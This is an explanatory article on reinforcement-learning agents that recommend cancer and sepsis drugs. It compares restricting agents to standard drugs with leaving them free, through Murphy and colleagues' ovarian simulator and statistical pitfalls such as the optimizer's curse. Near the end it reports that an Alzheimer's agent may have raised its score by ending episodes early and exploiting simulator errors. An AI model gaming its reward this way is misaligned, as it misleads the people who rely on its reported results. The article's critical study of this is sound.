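# Restricting a clinical reinforcement-learning agent to standard, well-evidenced drugs: safety and performance

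## Treatment agents, their choices and what counts as a standard drug

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions that earns the highest possible score. A clinical agent observes a patient's condition, picks a treatment, and observes the condition again hours or weeks later. Its score usually depends on whether the patient lives. Researchers have built such agents for sepsis, mechanical ventilation, diabetes and cancer, mostly from the records of past patients.

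A clinical reinforcement-learning agent can recommend a drug that few patients in its data received. One remedy is to limit its choices to drugs that doctors commonly use, that a guideline recommends, or that an authority has approved. These criteria produce different lists, and the designer's choice among them matters a good deal.

### One patient, several lines of chemotherapy

After surgery, a woman with epithelial ovarian cancer typically first receives carboplatin, a platinum compound, and paclitaxel. If the cancer comes back, she moves to a second line of chemotherapy, then perhaps a third, and oncologists agree less about what to give with each line. Murphy, Nasir-Moin and colleagues (2021) turned this sequence into a problem for a reinforcement-learning agent in *Patient level simulation and reinforcement learning to discover novel strategies*.

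The *state* is the information the agent has about the patient at a given moment. Here it includes whether she currently needs treatment, how many months have passed since treatment began, how long she has been on her current drugs, her age and race, and the stage and grade of her tumour. An oncologist would also know about lingering side effects, the patient's preferences, her earlier responses to platinum and her BRCA mutation status, none of which the simulated patient has. *Management of Patients with Epithelial Ovarian Cancer*, a comparison of seven guidelines, lists all four among the factors that guide the choice of treatment at relapse.

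The *action* is the treatment for the next 30 days, either one drug or a combination. The *action space* is the full set of treatments the agent may choose from. The *reward* is a score of plus one for every month the patient survives and minus one when she dies. Nausea and nerve damage do not affect the reward, so the agent has no incentive to avoid a toxic drug unless the drug also shortens life.

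A *policy* is a rule for choosing which treatment to give in each state. In *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, Liu, See and colleagues (2020) compare a policy to a clinical protocol, but one that can use more detail about the individual patient.

The *value* of a treatment in a given state, written Q(s,a), is the total reward the agent expects if it gives that treatment now and follows its policy afterwards. Each time a simulated patient's history ends, the agent uses the stored month-by-month histories to correct its estimates:

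Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here r is the month's reward, s′ is the patient's new state and a′ is the next treatment. Murphy and colleagues set γ to 0.99, which makes later months count slightly less than earlier ones, and α to 0.01, which keeps each correction small. Suppose the agent's estimate for carboplatin plus paclitaxel is 30 for this patient. She survives the month, which earns a reward of 1, and the agent's estimate for her new state is 31. The new target is 1 + 0.99 × 31 = 31.69, so the agent moves its old estimate a hundredth of the way there, to about 30.02. Over many patients, a death lowers the estimates for the treatments that came before it, including those given several months earlier, so the agent can learn to choose a treatment that makes the next month worse but the following year better.

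Once training ends, the agent gives whichever treatment has the highest estimated value. A drug with a badly inflated estimate will therefore win.

### Learning in a simulator and learning from records

Early in training, Murphy and colleagues' agent made nine out of ten choices at random. No hospital could allow that with patients, and researchers have two ways to avoid it.

One approach is to build a learned simulator, a model fitted to patient data that generates artificial patients. Murphy and colleagues used the records of 225 women who had died of the disease or with it, from a public collection, The Cancer Genome Atlas. They fitted two Cox regressions, which model how age, tumour stage, treatment and other features affect the risk of an event over time. One regression gave the chance of death each month and the other the chance of remission. The agent then treated 200,000 simulated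 patients. Such a simulator produces an outcome for every treatment on its list, even a drug that only one or two real women took, and its output does not show how many patients each outcome is based on.

The alternative is offline learning, in which the agent learns a policy from existing records without treating real or simulated patients. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Neural Network for Dynamic Treatment Recommendation* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2018) applies this approach to 22,865 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reason for learning offline, which is that it avoids the ethical and practical problems of experimenting on patients in real time. However, the agent cannot test treatments itself. If doctors never gave a drug to patients in some state,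 the records hold no outcome for it, and the agent's estimate is an extrapolation.

The two approaches are more similar than they seem, because a learned simulator is built from the same sort of records and has the same gaps, which the model's assumptions fill.

They differ more in how the finished policy is judged. In a simulator, one can run the policy and count the survivors. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) did this in *ICU-Sepsis*, using a simulator they built from data on about 17,000 sepsis patients. Random treatment kept 78% of simulated patients alive, and the best possible policy kept 88% alive. These figures describe the simulator, and the researchers warn against using it to guide medical practice.

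Researchers who have only records need off-policy evaluation, which uses records of care under one policy to estimate how patients would have fared under another. The doctors' own pattern of choices is the *behaviour policy*. Suppose that of 100 patients in a given state, doctors gave drug A to 90 and drug B to 10, and the new policy would give everyone B. The simplest method sets aside the 90 and counts each of the other 10 as ten patients. If doctors had given B to only one patient, that patient would count for all 100. Matching patients become rarer with each successive decision. If doctors agree with the new policy one time in ten at each of three lines of therapy, about one patient in a thousand has a history that matches it throughout.

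Other methods fill the gaps with a model of outcomes, so their estimates are only as good as the model. All the usual methods also assume that the records contain the doctors' reasons for choosing each drug. If doctors reserved drug B for patients who looked frail but didn't record the frailty, B will look worse than it is.

### Someone always chooses the action space

An oncologist could in principle combine any existing chemotherapy drugs, but Murphy and colleagues limited even their "unrestricted" agent to the combinations in their data (107 among the women who had died), because their model could not calculate outcomes for the rest. They also barred the agent from withholding treatment while the simulated patient needed it.

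The cuts can be much larger. Wang and colleagues used MIMIC-III records, which contain 4,127 drugs, and kept the 1,000 most used, which covered 85.4% of all medication records. They left out the other 3,127 because they were rarely used, not because anyone had shown they were bad. For a second version, they grouped the 1,000 drugs into 180 categories using a standard international drug classification. Because an intensive-care patient gets several drugs a day, the agent chose sets of drugs, and even 180 categories allow 2¹⁸⁰ possible prescriptions.

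Grouping drugs into categories also changes how sensible an agent appears. Wang and colleagues measured overlap with doctors by dividing the number of drugs that both the agent and the doctor prescribed by the number that either prescribed. Their main agent scored 0.56 with categories and 0.41 with exact drugs, while its estimated mortality was similar (15.3% and 15.7%). Some of the difference in overlap arises because two different drugs from the same category count as agreement.

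Sepsis agents usually have far fewer options. Doctors treat the dangerously low blood pressure of sepsis with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Choudhary and colleagues follow a 2018 design by Komorowski and colleagues, which has five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, giving 25 possible actions. Reducing treatment to these actions requires merging drugs. *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference* (2024) converts each vasopressor to an equivalent amount of norepinephrine by dividing phenylephrine doses by 10 and dopamine doses by 100, and multiplying vasopressin doses by 2.5. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) does the same for five vasopressors, and pools crystalloids, colloids and blood products into a single fluid volume. An agent limited to these actions cannot choose vasopressin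 over norepinephrine, because both count towards the same vasopressor dose.

Sepsis does not require this choice. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) separates vasopressors into three groups: norepinephrine and phenylephrine; vasopressin and angiotensin II; and epinephrine, dopamine and dobutamine.

### Choosing a drug and choosing a dose

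Much of the evidence on clinical agents concerns doses. Liu and colleagues reviewed 21 intensive-care studies from 2010 to 2019. Sixteen were about dosing, three about the timing of an intervention and one about target laboratory values. Only one, on Wang and colleagues' system, was about which medications to give.

Recent sepsis work still tends to define safety in terms of dose. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) counts two kinds of unsafe action: giving a high vasopressor dose when a patient's mean arterial pressure is already above 95 mmHg, and giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid when the pressure is severely low.

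Because doses have an order, one can make a fair guess about 10 units if doctors have often given 5 and often given 15, whereas experience with paclitaxel is a poor guide to an unrelated compound. But a table of 25 separate cells ignores the order of doses and treats each cell as its own treatment, so a cell that doctors rarely used raises the same statistical problem as a rare drug. Sepsis studies are therefore somewhat informative about thin data, but much less so about the danger of unfamiliar drugs, since every cell holds treatments that intensive-care doctors know well.

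### Three meanings of "standard"

A drug may count as standard because doctors often use it. Murphy and colleagues ran a second, restricted agent that could choose only combinations occurring at least five times in their data, to keep it from learning from rare combinations that doctors had given in unusual circumstances. Their data consisted of one-month periods, so one woman who stayed on the same treatment for five months might have been enough, depending on what they counted. Choudhary and colleagues instead count how often doctors gave a treatment to patients in a particular state, which is called the treatment's *support*. They raised the threshold from 5 uses to 20 to get more accurate estimates. Counting by state is stricter, because a drug can be common overall but almost never used in similar patients. Under either method, a treatment can qualify because doctors often use it, even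 if it is a poor choice.

A drug may instead be standard because a guideline recommends it. In American cancer care the main guidelines come from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of leading cancer centres. As NCCN's *The Room Where It Happens* (2025) describes the process, panels of specialists from the member centres meet every year to go through new data, and vote on changes where they need to. Each recommendation carries a category, which combines the strength of the evidence with the degree of agreement on the panel. *Prostate Cancer Biomarkers with a Focus on Galectin-3* reproduces the definitions:

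| Category | Evidence | Does the panel think the treatment appropriate? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-level: at least one randomised phase III trial, or robust meta-analyses | Yes, at least 85% |
| 2A | Lower-level | Yes, at least 85% |
| 2B | Lower-level | Yes, at least 50% but under 85% |
| 3 | Any level | Major disagreement |

Every recommendation is category 2A unless the guideline marks it otherwise, so a drug can be fully "recommended" without support from a randomised trial. According to NCCN, most insurance plans cover categories 1 and 2A, but only some cover 2B.

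A separate set of labels in NCCN's *At a Glance* ranks treatments as preferred, recommended, or useful in certain circumstances. The same treatment can carry different labels for different patients. In The ASCO Post's *2026 NCCN Clinical Practice Guidelines in Oncology Key Updates Across Tumor Types*, a prostate cancer combination that includes niraparib and abiraterone is "useful in certain circumstances" for patients with a BRCA2 mutation and extensive spread, and a category 2B choice for some of those with limited spread.

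Murphy and colleagues also built a guideline agent that follows a fixed rule instead of learning. It picks at random among NCCN's preferred regimens and, if the cancer returns, at random among the other recommended ones. It uses NCCN's preference labels but not its evidence categories.

Finally, a drug may be standard because a regulator, hospital or health service has put it on an approved list. These lists vary from place to place. NCCN's *Ovarian Cancer* (2023), an edition for Poland, notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved the drugs in NCCN guidelines, but strikes through the recommendations that are not feasible or available in Poland. It adds that PARP inhibitors, a newer class of ovarian cancer drug, are available there but may not be reimbursed.

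A drug can pass one of these tests and fail another. Mirvetuximab soravtansine is an antibody that carries a toxin to tumour cells with a particular receptor. In 2026 the American Society of Clinical Oncology recommended it for patients whose tumours have that receptor and resist platinum, as CancerNetwork reports in *ASCO Issues First Living Guideline for Recurrent Ovarian Cancer Treatment*. *Management of Recurrence in Ovarian Cancer* still described its approval as recent in 2025. The treatment histories that Murphy and colleagues used date from 2018 or earlier, so a frequency test on them would exclude the drug.

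The FDA can also approve a treatment before the guideline is updated. It approved pembrolizumab plus paclitaxel for some platinum-resistant patients in February 2026, and Targeted Oncology lists the combination among the topics likely to be revisited soon in the same guideline.

Aldesleukin, an immune-stimulating drug, is not a standard treatment for ovarian cancer, but the unrestricted agent of Murphy and colleagues came to give it almost continuously. The FDA approved aldesleukin in the 1990s for kidney cancer and melanoma, so a list of approved drugs would have allowed it unless the list also limited each drug to the diseases it was approved for.

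### What a restriction costs and what it prevents

Wang and colleagues worried that an agent without supervision from doctors would stray from their prescriptions and put patients at risk. When they trained an agent on outcomes alone, its overlap with the doctors' exact drugs was only 0.06, compared with 0.41 for an agent that they also trained to imitate doctors.

Unusual prescriptions are not necessarily harmful. The outcome-only agent had an estimated mortality of 21.2%, slightly lower than the 22.1% of a comparable model that only imitated doctors. These figures do not establish that its unusual prescriptions were harmless, because estimates of this kind are least reliable where the agent departs furthest from what doctors did.

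Evaluating a restriction means measuring both the benefit lost by patients whom an excluded drug would have helped and the harm avoided in patients who would otherwise have received a drug whose estimated benefit was high only by chance. If an agent knew the true effect of every treatment, a shorter list would not improve its results, because it could already choose any drug on that list. The case for restriction on grounds of survival therefore depends on how large the agent's errors are and whether they mainly affect its estimates for the excluded drugs.

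## The ovarian cancer simulation: restricted and unrestricted agents compared

Murphy and colleagues ran a restricted and an unrestricted agent in the same learned simulator and measured how long the simulated patients lived. The restricted agent's patients lived slightly longer than the unrestricted agent's, and those of the guideline agent, which does not learn, lived longest. The paper's abstract still presents the restriction as a disappointment, because the restricted agent did not find a stable policy. Whether any of this applies to real patients depends on how the simulator turned a few hundred medical histories into survival times.

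### From medical histories to a simulator

Murphy and colleagues started with 609 women in The Cancer Genome Atlas. They discarded treatment lines that had no drug names or began and ended on the same day, which left 460 women. They then excluded the 235 who had not died. The remaining 225 had a mean age of 60, and nine in ten had stage IIIC or IV disease, in which the cancer has usually spread widely through the abdomen or beyond it. The researchers divided each woman's history into 30-day periods and listed the drugs she was taking in each. The resulting 5,931 monthly records contain the 107 drug combinations that the unrestricted agent could choose from.

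They did not have to exclude the women who were still alive. A Cox regression can use a woman who was alive at her last visit as evidence that she survived at least that long. Excluding these women halved the full group of 460. It also removed 20 of the 127 combinations from the action space, because every woman who had received those 20 was still alive.

In the simulator, a patient's risk of death at a given time follows the standard Cox formula:

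λ(t) = λ₀(t) × exp(βX)

Here λ₀(t) is the baseline risk, the same for every patient, t months after treatment began. X is a list of the patient's features: her current treatment, whether she is in remission, how many lines of treatment she has already had, her age and race, and her tumour's stage and grade. β holds a weight for each feature. If the weight for a drug combination gives a multiplier of 0.8, a woman taking it has 80% of the risk of a similar woman on the comparison treatment.

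The simulator uses these risks to determine at random whether the patient dies that month. If she lives, the second regression gives the chance that she enters remission. Its baseline depends on the time since her previous remission or relapse. A patient in remission takes no drugs until the cancer returns.

This design limits what any agent can discover. As the paper describes it, the death model has one weight per combination and no terms that would let a drug work better in one woman than in another. If aldesleukin carries the lowest risk of death for one patient, it carries the lowest risk for every patient, at any age and stage, in month 2 or month 60. A drug also keeps its effect on the risk of death as the tumour becomes resistant, although resistance was one of the researchers' reasons for studying sequences of treatment. The best choice also depends somewhat on the remission model,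 since a combination could be mediocre at preventing death but good at bringing on remission. Still, it is not surprising for an agent in this simulator to give nearly everyone the same drug nearly all the time.

The weights are also based on little data, with 225 deaths for 107 combinations, or about two deaths per combination. Murphy and colleagues added a penalty that pulls every weight towards zero. This reduces extreme estimates but does not make up for the lack of data.

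### What the agents did

Both learning agents were deep Q-networks, in which a neural network (here with six hidden layers) takes in the patient's state and estimates the value of every available treatment. The share of random choices fell from 90% to 5% during training. The restricted agent had the same design but chose from a shorter list of treatments (combinations with at least five occurrences), and the researchers trained it on five times as many patients.

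| Who chose the treatment | Simulated patients | Mean survival, first 1,000 patients (months) | Mean survival, last 1,000 patients (months) | Typical choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted agent | 200,000 | 32.3 | 42.9 | Aldesleukin, almost continuously |
| Restricted agent | 1,000,000 | 43.4 | 45.5 | Gemcitabine plus tamoxifen, then various others |
| Guideline agent | 200,000 | 49.5 (all patients) | 49.5 (all patients) | NCCN's preferred regimens, then its other recommended ones |
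| Clinicians | None (225 real patients) | 26.4 (all patients) | 26.4 (all patients) | Carboplatin plus paclitaxel, then topotecan, doxorubicin, carboplatin or paclitaxel alone |

After about 50,000 patients, the unrestricted agent learned to use aldesleukin and kept using it. Aldesleukin is a manufactured form of interleukin-2. Doctors had tried it in ovarian cancer, but never as routine care. *Immunotherapeutic approaches to ovarian cancer treatment* lists one such trial, with 24 patients.

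The restricted agent improved slowly until about 450,000 patients and had not clearly settled after a million. Its gain over the whole of training was 2.1 months. This missed the significance threshold of 0.05 that Murphy and colleagues had set, although they call the improvement significant. Their test gave p = 0.099, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in ten.

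### Shortening the list did as much as learning

Because the agents begin by choosing mostly at random, their results for the first 1,000 patients show roughly what random prescribing from each list achieves. The unrestricted agent, choosing from all 107 combinations, achieved 32.3 months, while the agent restricted to common combinations achieved 43.4, a difference of 11.1 months. After 200,000 patients, learning had added 10.6 months to the unrestricted agent's result, bringing it to 42.9 months, still slightly below the restricted agent's result from its first 1,000 patients.

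The 11 months mainly reflect the harm that the worst treatments on the list do under random prescribing, not how much protection a restriction provides. Suppose that 90 of the 107 combinations carried a 2% risk of death each month and the other 17 carried an 8% risk. A patient who took a random combination every month would face an average monthly risk of about 3% and live about 34 months on average. Without the 17 riskier combinations, she would live about 50. A trained agent gains much less from their removal because it learns to avoid treatments that look deadly. The usual worry is that rare treatments will look better than they are.

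The treatments that look deadly in the simulator may look that way only because doctors saved them for women who had run out of other options. The model adjusts for the number of earlier lines of treatment and the time since treatment began, but it has no direct measure of how ill each woman was.

The trained agent restricted to common combinations reached 45.5 months, 2.6 more than the unrestricted agent's 42.9. The unrestricted agent could choose every combination open to the restricted agent, and both treated patients in the same simulator, so it could have followed the restricted agent's policy and reached the same 45.5 months. The difference therefore cannot mean that the common combinations included a better treatment than the full list did. The unrestricted agent could also have copied the guideline agent, which chose only combinations that appear in the data, and reached 49.5 months.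 It therefore fell at least 6.6 months short of the best policy available to it.

Aldesleukin was not a particularly good choice even by the simulator's standard, because giving it almost continuously did only about as well as choosing common combinations at random. The unrestricted agent had found a treatment that was better than the average of a poor set of options, and then stopped improving.

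The small size of the differences may explain why. If the monthly risk of death is constant, a mean survival of 42.9 months corresponds to a monthly risk of 2.3%, and 49.5 months to 2.0%. Telling two such treatments apart by trying each for a month at a time takes tens of thousands of trials. Once only one in twenty choices was random, the agent randomly picked any particular one of the 107 combinations about once in 2,000 decisions. A shorter list gives each treatment more trials, which helps the agent learn but has nothing to do with patient safety. A better learning method might have removed this advantage.

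The 2.6-month difference also comes from an uneven comparison, between one agent trained on a million patients and another trained on 200,000. It may also be only just statistically significant. A p-value of 0.099 for a difference of 2.1 months between two groups of 1,000 implies that survival times had a standard deviation of about 28 months. If survival varied as much among the unrestricted agent's patients, a difference of 2.6 months is just past the usual threshold for significance. Simulating patients takes little computing, so the researchers could have settled this by running each finished policy on another 100,000. The larger uncertainty comes from fitting the simulator to 225 women, and more simulated patients would not have reduced it.

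### Common drugs, used in an uncommon way

Even when limited to common combinations, the agent did not follow standard practice. It tended to start patients on gemcitabine, a chemotherapy drug, plus tamoxifen, a hormone blocker best known for treating breast cancer. This opening choice would surprise an oncologist because it contains no platinum compound. The agent later switched to combinations such as cisplatin plus tamoxifen, or carboplatin with docetaxel and paclitaxel.

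*Gene networks and expression quantitative trait loci associated with adjuvant chemotherapy response* reports that 96% of ovarian cancer patients in the same atlas who received platinum after surgery also received a taxane, the drug family that includes paclitaxel. Only 9% received gemcitabine and 2.2% tamoxifen. Doctors may well use both drugs more often after a relapse, but the restricted agent gave them to newly diagnosed patients.

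The restriction allowed this because it counted a combination's uses across all patients in the data rather than only similar ones. A combination that doctors reserved for fourth-line treatment could therefore be available to a woman starting first-line treatment.

Five occurrences is also a low threshold. Murphy and colleagues standardised their drug names with an index from a Georgia Tech website that also offers survival analyses of the atlas by drug and cancer type. For each cancer, the site's menu shows only drugs that at least 30 patients with that cancer took, according to Georgia Tech's *Three Methods of Accessing Data*.

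Murphy and colleagues do not report how many women took aldesleukin. Its absence from the restricted agent's typical choices suggests but does not prove that it occurred fewer than five times. The unrestricted agent's whole policy would then be based on at most four women if they counted patients, or at most four months of treatment, possibly in a single woman, if they counted monthly records.

Neither agent could choose drugs after a relapse the way an oncologist does, because the simulated patients' state leaves out the platinum-free interval, the time since the last platinum treatment. Doctors use this interval to judge how sensitive a cancer is to platinum, which *Comparison of Second-Line Chemotherapies for First-Relapsed High-Grade Serous Ovarian Cancer* describes as the key factor in the choice. They class a cancer that returns after 12 months or more as sensitive and one that returns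 after 6 to 12 months as partially sensitive. Leaving out the interval also distorts the estimates. Doctors give some drugs mainly to women whose cancer has stopped responding to platinum, so a model without the interval will count some of these women's deaths as effects of the drugs.

### How long did the clinicians' patients live?

In the published figures, every agent outperforms the doctors from the first 1,000 patients. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that this is a bad sign. The survival model needs improvement if it shows nearly random chemotherapy outperforming oncologists.

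The mean survival of 26.4 that the paper reports for patients treated by clinicians may be part of the problem, because it looks like the average number of monthly records per patient. Dividing the 5,931 monthly records by 225 patients gives the same number. The paper's summary of the patients gives a mean overall survival of 1,141 days, or 38 periods of 30 days, so the records seem to cover only part of each woman's survival.

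The larger group has the same shortfall. Its 9,296 records for 460 women average about 20 per woman, but the women's mean recorded survival or follow-up was 1,018 days, or 34 periods. Discarded treatment lines and records that end with the last treatment could explain some of the missing months. The paper does not discuss the discrepancy, so I inferred these explanations from its totals.

If 38 months is the right baseline, the results look more sensible. Random prescribing from the full list does about six months worse than the doctors. The trained unrestricted agent's lead over the doctors shrinks from 16.5 months to about 5, and the restricted agent's from 19 to 7.5. But random prescribing from the common combinations would still beat the doctors by more than five months, which remains odd.

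Murphy and colleagues may instead have fitted the death model to the same shortened histories. Simulated patients would then die too early as well, and 26.4 would be the fair comparison. In that case, none of the figures would be a survival time in the ordinary sense, and random treatment would beat the doctors on the simulator's timescale. The order of the three agents is the same either way, because they share a simulator.

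A better baseline would be a model of the doctors' choices, run on simulated patients alongside the agents. Comparing simulated patients with real ones mixes the effect of the treatments with the simulator's errors.

### Why the guideline agent came first

Murphy and colleagues regard the guideline agent's 49.5 months as an encouraging validation of both the simulation and the NCCN guidelines. One result can hardly validate both, because a reader can take it as support for one only if they already have other reasons to trust the other.

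The survival of the doctors' patients gives a reason to doubt the simulator. According to the paper, the doctors' regimens mirrored the guidelines. If so, an accurate simulator should predict about the same survival for the guideline agent's patients as for the doctors' patients, but this one predicts 11 to 23 months more, depending on the baseline. Some of the gap could be real, since oncologists' choices vary a good deal in later lines of treatment and the guideline edition dates from 2019, after the women were treated. But newer drugs cannot explain it, because the guideline agent used only combinations that were already in the data, and a gain of a year or more from closer adherence alone would be extraordinary.

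Within the simulator, the comparison with the restricted agent is more informative. The guideline agent picks at random from its list, yet it did six months better than nearly random picks from the frequency list and four months better than the agent that had learned on that list. The guideline agent also holds some regimens back until the cancer returns, so its advantage could come from the list, the order or both. Murphy and colleagues did not train an agent on the guideline list, which would have shown whether learning adds anything once a guideline has narrowed the choices.

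They do propose a way to test the simulator. Guidelines have changed over the decades and survival has improved, so one could treat simulated patients according to successive editions of the guidelines and check whether their survival improves in the same way. They also want to try the agent on patients whose records weren't used to build the simulator. They estimate that a sufficient dataset would need at least ten times as many patients, and ideally a hundred times as many.

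Their remaining worry is that the simulator doesn't model toxicity. This directly affects the comparison of drug lists, because one reason to restrict an agent to familiar drugs is that doctors know what those drugs do to people, and the simulation doesn't measure the benefit of that knowledge.

### Later simulators

*Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) rewards an agent for how well it gathers information, selects a treatment and reasons, rather than for simulated survival. The researchers built the environment from the records of past patients, and the agent must gather information about a patient before it recommends a treatment. After training, a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, earned a higher reward than OpenAI's GPT-5.2. An agent trained this way can't raise its reward by inflating a survival estimate, but a high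 reward isn't evidence that patients would live longer.

Brady and Yeh (2026), in *ALPACA*, kept the learned simulator and added a safeguard. To simulate Alzheimer's disease, they trained a neural network to predict a patient's next visit from earlier visits and medication. The training data came from 12,984 visits by 1,905 participants in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a long-running American study. The agent makes a decision every six months for up to 11 years. It earns points when a composite memory score rises and loses them when the score falls.

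The agent chooses among 16 classes of drugs, including statins, steroids, antidepressants and Alzheimer's treatments, or prescribes no medication. Pooling drugs into classes gives each class more patients than any single drug would have. Combinations are still uncommon, because the agent may prescribe any set of classes. This allows 65,536 choices, about five for every visit in the data.

As a safeguard, the environment checks after each step whether every feature of the predicted patient lies within three standard deviations of its average in the training data. If any feature falls outside that range, the episode ends with a reward of zero for that step. Brady and Yeh intend this to keep agents from earning points through the simulator's errors. The ovarian simulator had no comparable check.

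They also ran a baseline that the ovarian study lacked, a model that imitates doctors' prescriptions inside the simulator. Over 1,000 simulated patients, the best agent gained an average of 3.4 points, while the imitation model lost 13.7 and no treatment lost 17.8. A simple guideline rule, which starts Alzheimer's drugs once the memory score falls below a cutoff, lost 15.1. The rule scored below every learning agent, the reverse of the ovarian cancer result. The diseases and rewards differ, and neither simulator is enough to conclude whether guidelines or learning agents do better in general.

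The safeguard itself may explain part of the agents' lead. An untreated patient loses about one point per step, so the zero reward, which Brady and Yeh call neutral, lets an agent avoid losses by ending the episode of a patient who is getting worse. Dividing each policy's total reward by its reward per step gives a rough episode length of about 19 steps for no treatment, the imitation of doctors and the guideline rule, and 12 or 13 for the best agent. The best agent's episodes seem to have ended years earlier, which would also make its final memory score look better, since patients had less time to decline. Earlier endings cannot explain the whole lead, because the best agent's patients gained points on the average step.

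Brady and Yeh argue that their agents were not exploiting errors, because the choice to treat or not depended on sensible features such as memory and brain volume. But an agent can use the right features and still misjudge a drug's effects. Their tests of the simulator do not rule this out. They compared its predictions with the real course of held-out patients, under the medication those patients had taken, and found no significant difference. This test was more demanding than the one the ovarian simulator faced, but it cannot show whether the predictions hold for drug combinations that no patient took.

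The three-standard-deviation check has the same weakness, because it applies only to the predicted patient and doesn't account for how many real patients took the treatment. If the simulator predicts a modest, plausible improvement from a combination that only one person received, the prediction passes.

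## Why an unrestricted agent picks rare drugs, and what a restriction costs in theory

An estimate based on one or two patients can be much too high or much too low. An agent that gives whichever drug has the highest estimate will choose drugs it overrates more often than drugs it underrates. The estimates for the drugs it chooses will therefore be too high on average, even if the errors cancel out over the whole list.

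The estimate for any drug has three parts:

estimate = true value + bias + noise

Noise or bias in the data can make an agent rank a rare drug first. Noise is chance variation among the patients who took the drug, and it shrinks as their number grows. Bias is an error that remains even with more patients of the same kind, for example because doctors gave the drug mainly to unusually fit people. Q-learning, the method behind many clinical agents, can then spread the error to other estimates. Even a drug's true value can mislead the agent if that value counts months of life but ignores side effects.

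### The highest of many noisy estimates

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described how noise affects decisions in general. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each is estimated with a random error that has a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three is 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the highest estimate is about two standard deviations above zero on average, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) traces the effect to Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of the highest estimate is at least as large as the highest of the estimates' individual averages.

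Suppose every drug for a certain cancer gives a mean survival of 36 months, with a standard deviation of 24 months between patients. The data include ten standard drugs with 100 patients each and fifty rare drugs with 2 patients each. The standard error, which is the typical chance error in a drug's average survival, is 24/√100 = 2.4 months for a standard drug and 24/√2 ≈ 17 months for a rare one.

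If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of ten estimates is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, and the highest of fifty is 2.25 above it. The best-looking standard drug then has an estimate of about 36 + 1.54 × 2.4 = 40 months, and the best-looking rare drug about 36 + 2.25 × 17 = 74 months. The agent will give a rare drug almost every time and predict that it will double survival, but its patients will live 36 months on average. Real survival times include a few very long ones, which would raise the highest rare-drug estimate further.

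The small number of patients per drug adds more to the error here than the large number of drugs. Doubling the rare drugs from fifty to a hundred would raise the expected highest error by about 12%, while halving the patients per drug from two to one would raise it by 41%.

The agent's forecast is 38 months too high, but its patients have lost nothing, because no drug on the list was better. Patients care about avoiding a bad choice, which is a different problem from an inflated forecast. *Valuing Winners* (2026) treats the two separately and finds that the best statistical correction depends on whether the decision-maker wants an accurate forecast for the chosen option or the smallest loss from choosing wrongly.

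A restriction can reduce survival if one of the fifty rare drugs is truly better, for example with a mean survival of 46 months. Even then, an unrestricted agent picks that drug only about one time in fifteen. This is better than picking at random from the fifty, but the survival estimates for the other 49 drugs all have errors of around 17 months, and one of those estimates is usually the highest.

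The best option is easier to identify when the options' true values are far apart. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the original paper gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. When neighbouring options are one standard error apart, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time. When they are three standard errors apart, this rises to 98%, and the average overestimate falls from 0.54 to 0.07 standard errors. In the drug example, one standard error is 2.4 months for the standard drugs but 17 months for the rare ones, and few cancer drugs differ by 17 months.

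Testing the finished agent in the model that trained it won't reveal the error, because the model has the same error in both training and testing. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated refugee placement so that no policy could beat random assignment to cities. The usual methods, which use a fitted model to estimate unobserved outcomes, still estimated employment gains of about 60%. A second model fitted to separate data is not a reliable check either, because it can share the first model's bias even though its random errors are independent. Murphy and colleagues measured survival gains in the simulator their agent trained in, so those gains may be inflated for the same reason.

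### Long survivors and fit patients

A drug that doctors try only after several others have failed reaches only women who have lived long enough to receive it. Suppose a woman starts chemotherapy, gets an unusual drug in month 49 and dies in month 55. She lived six months on that drug, but an analysis that counts survival from the start of treatment credits it with 55 months.

Epidemiologists call the first 48 months *immortal time* because she had to survive them to be counted as taking the drug. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 200 observational drug studies in which over three quarters had at least one avoidable bias from misaligned starting points.

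Immortal time can have a large effect on estimates, as it did in a study of ovarian cancer. Kuehne, Arvandi and colleagues (2022), in *Causal analyses with target trial emulation for real-world evidence*, estimated the effect of second-line chemotherapy on survival in several ways from the same records. Hansford and colleagues report that an analysis that included immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, so the treatment seemed to cut the risk of death by 44%. When the researchers aligned the starting points as a randomised trial would, the ratio was 1.12, with a confidence interval that included 1 (no effect). The actual trial had found a ratio of 1.01.

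The ovarian cancer simulator may contain the same mistake. Murphy and colleagues modeled the risk of death from their monthly records with a standard routine from the Python package lifelines. Unless the user supplies an entry time for each record, that routine treats a record from month 50 as 50 months of survival on the drug taken that month. Murphy and colleagues don't mention entry times. If they left them out, drugs taken late would look protective merely because of when they were taken.

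A count threshold can introduce a similar bias. Suppose a drug needs five monthly records to stay on the list, and only one woman took it. The drug stays if she lived to take it for five months, but not if she died after two. The threshold would then favour rare drugs whose few patients did well. Counting patients instead of months avoids this.

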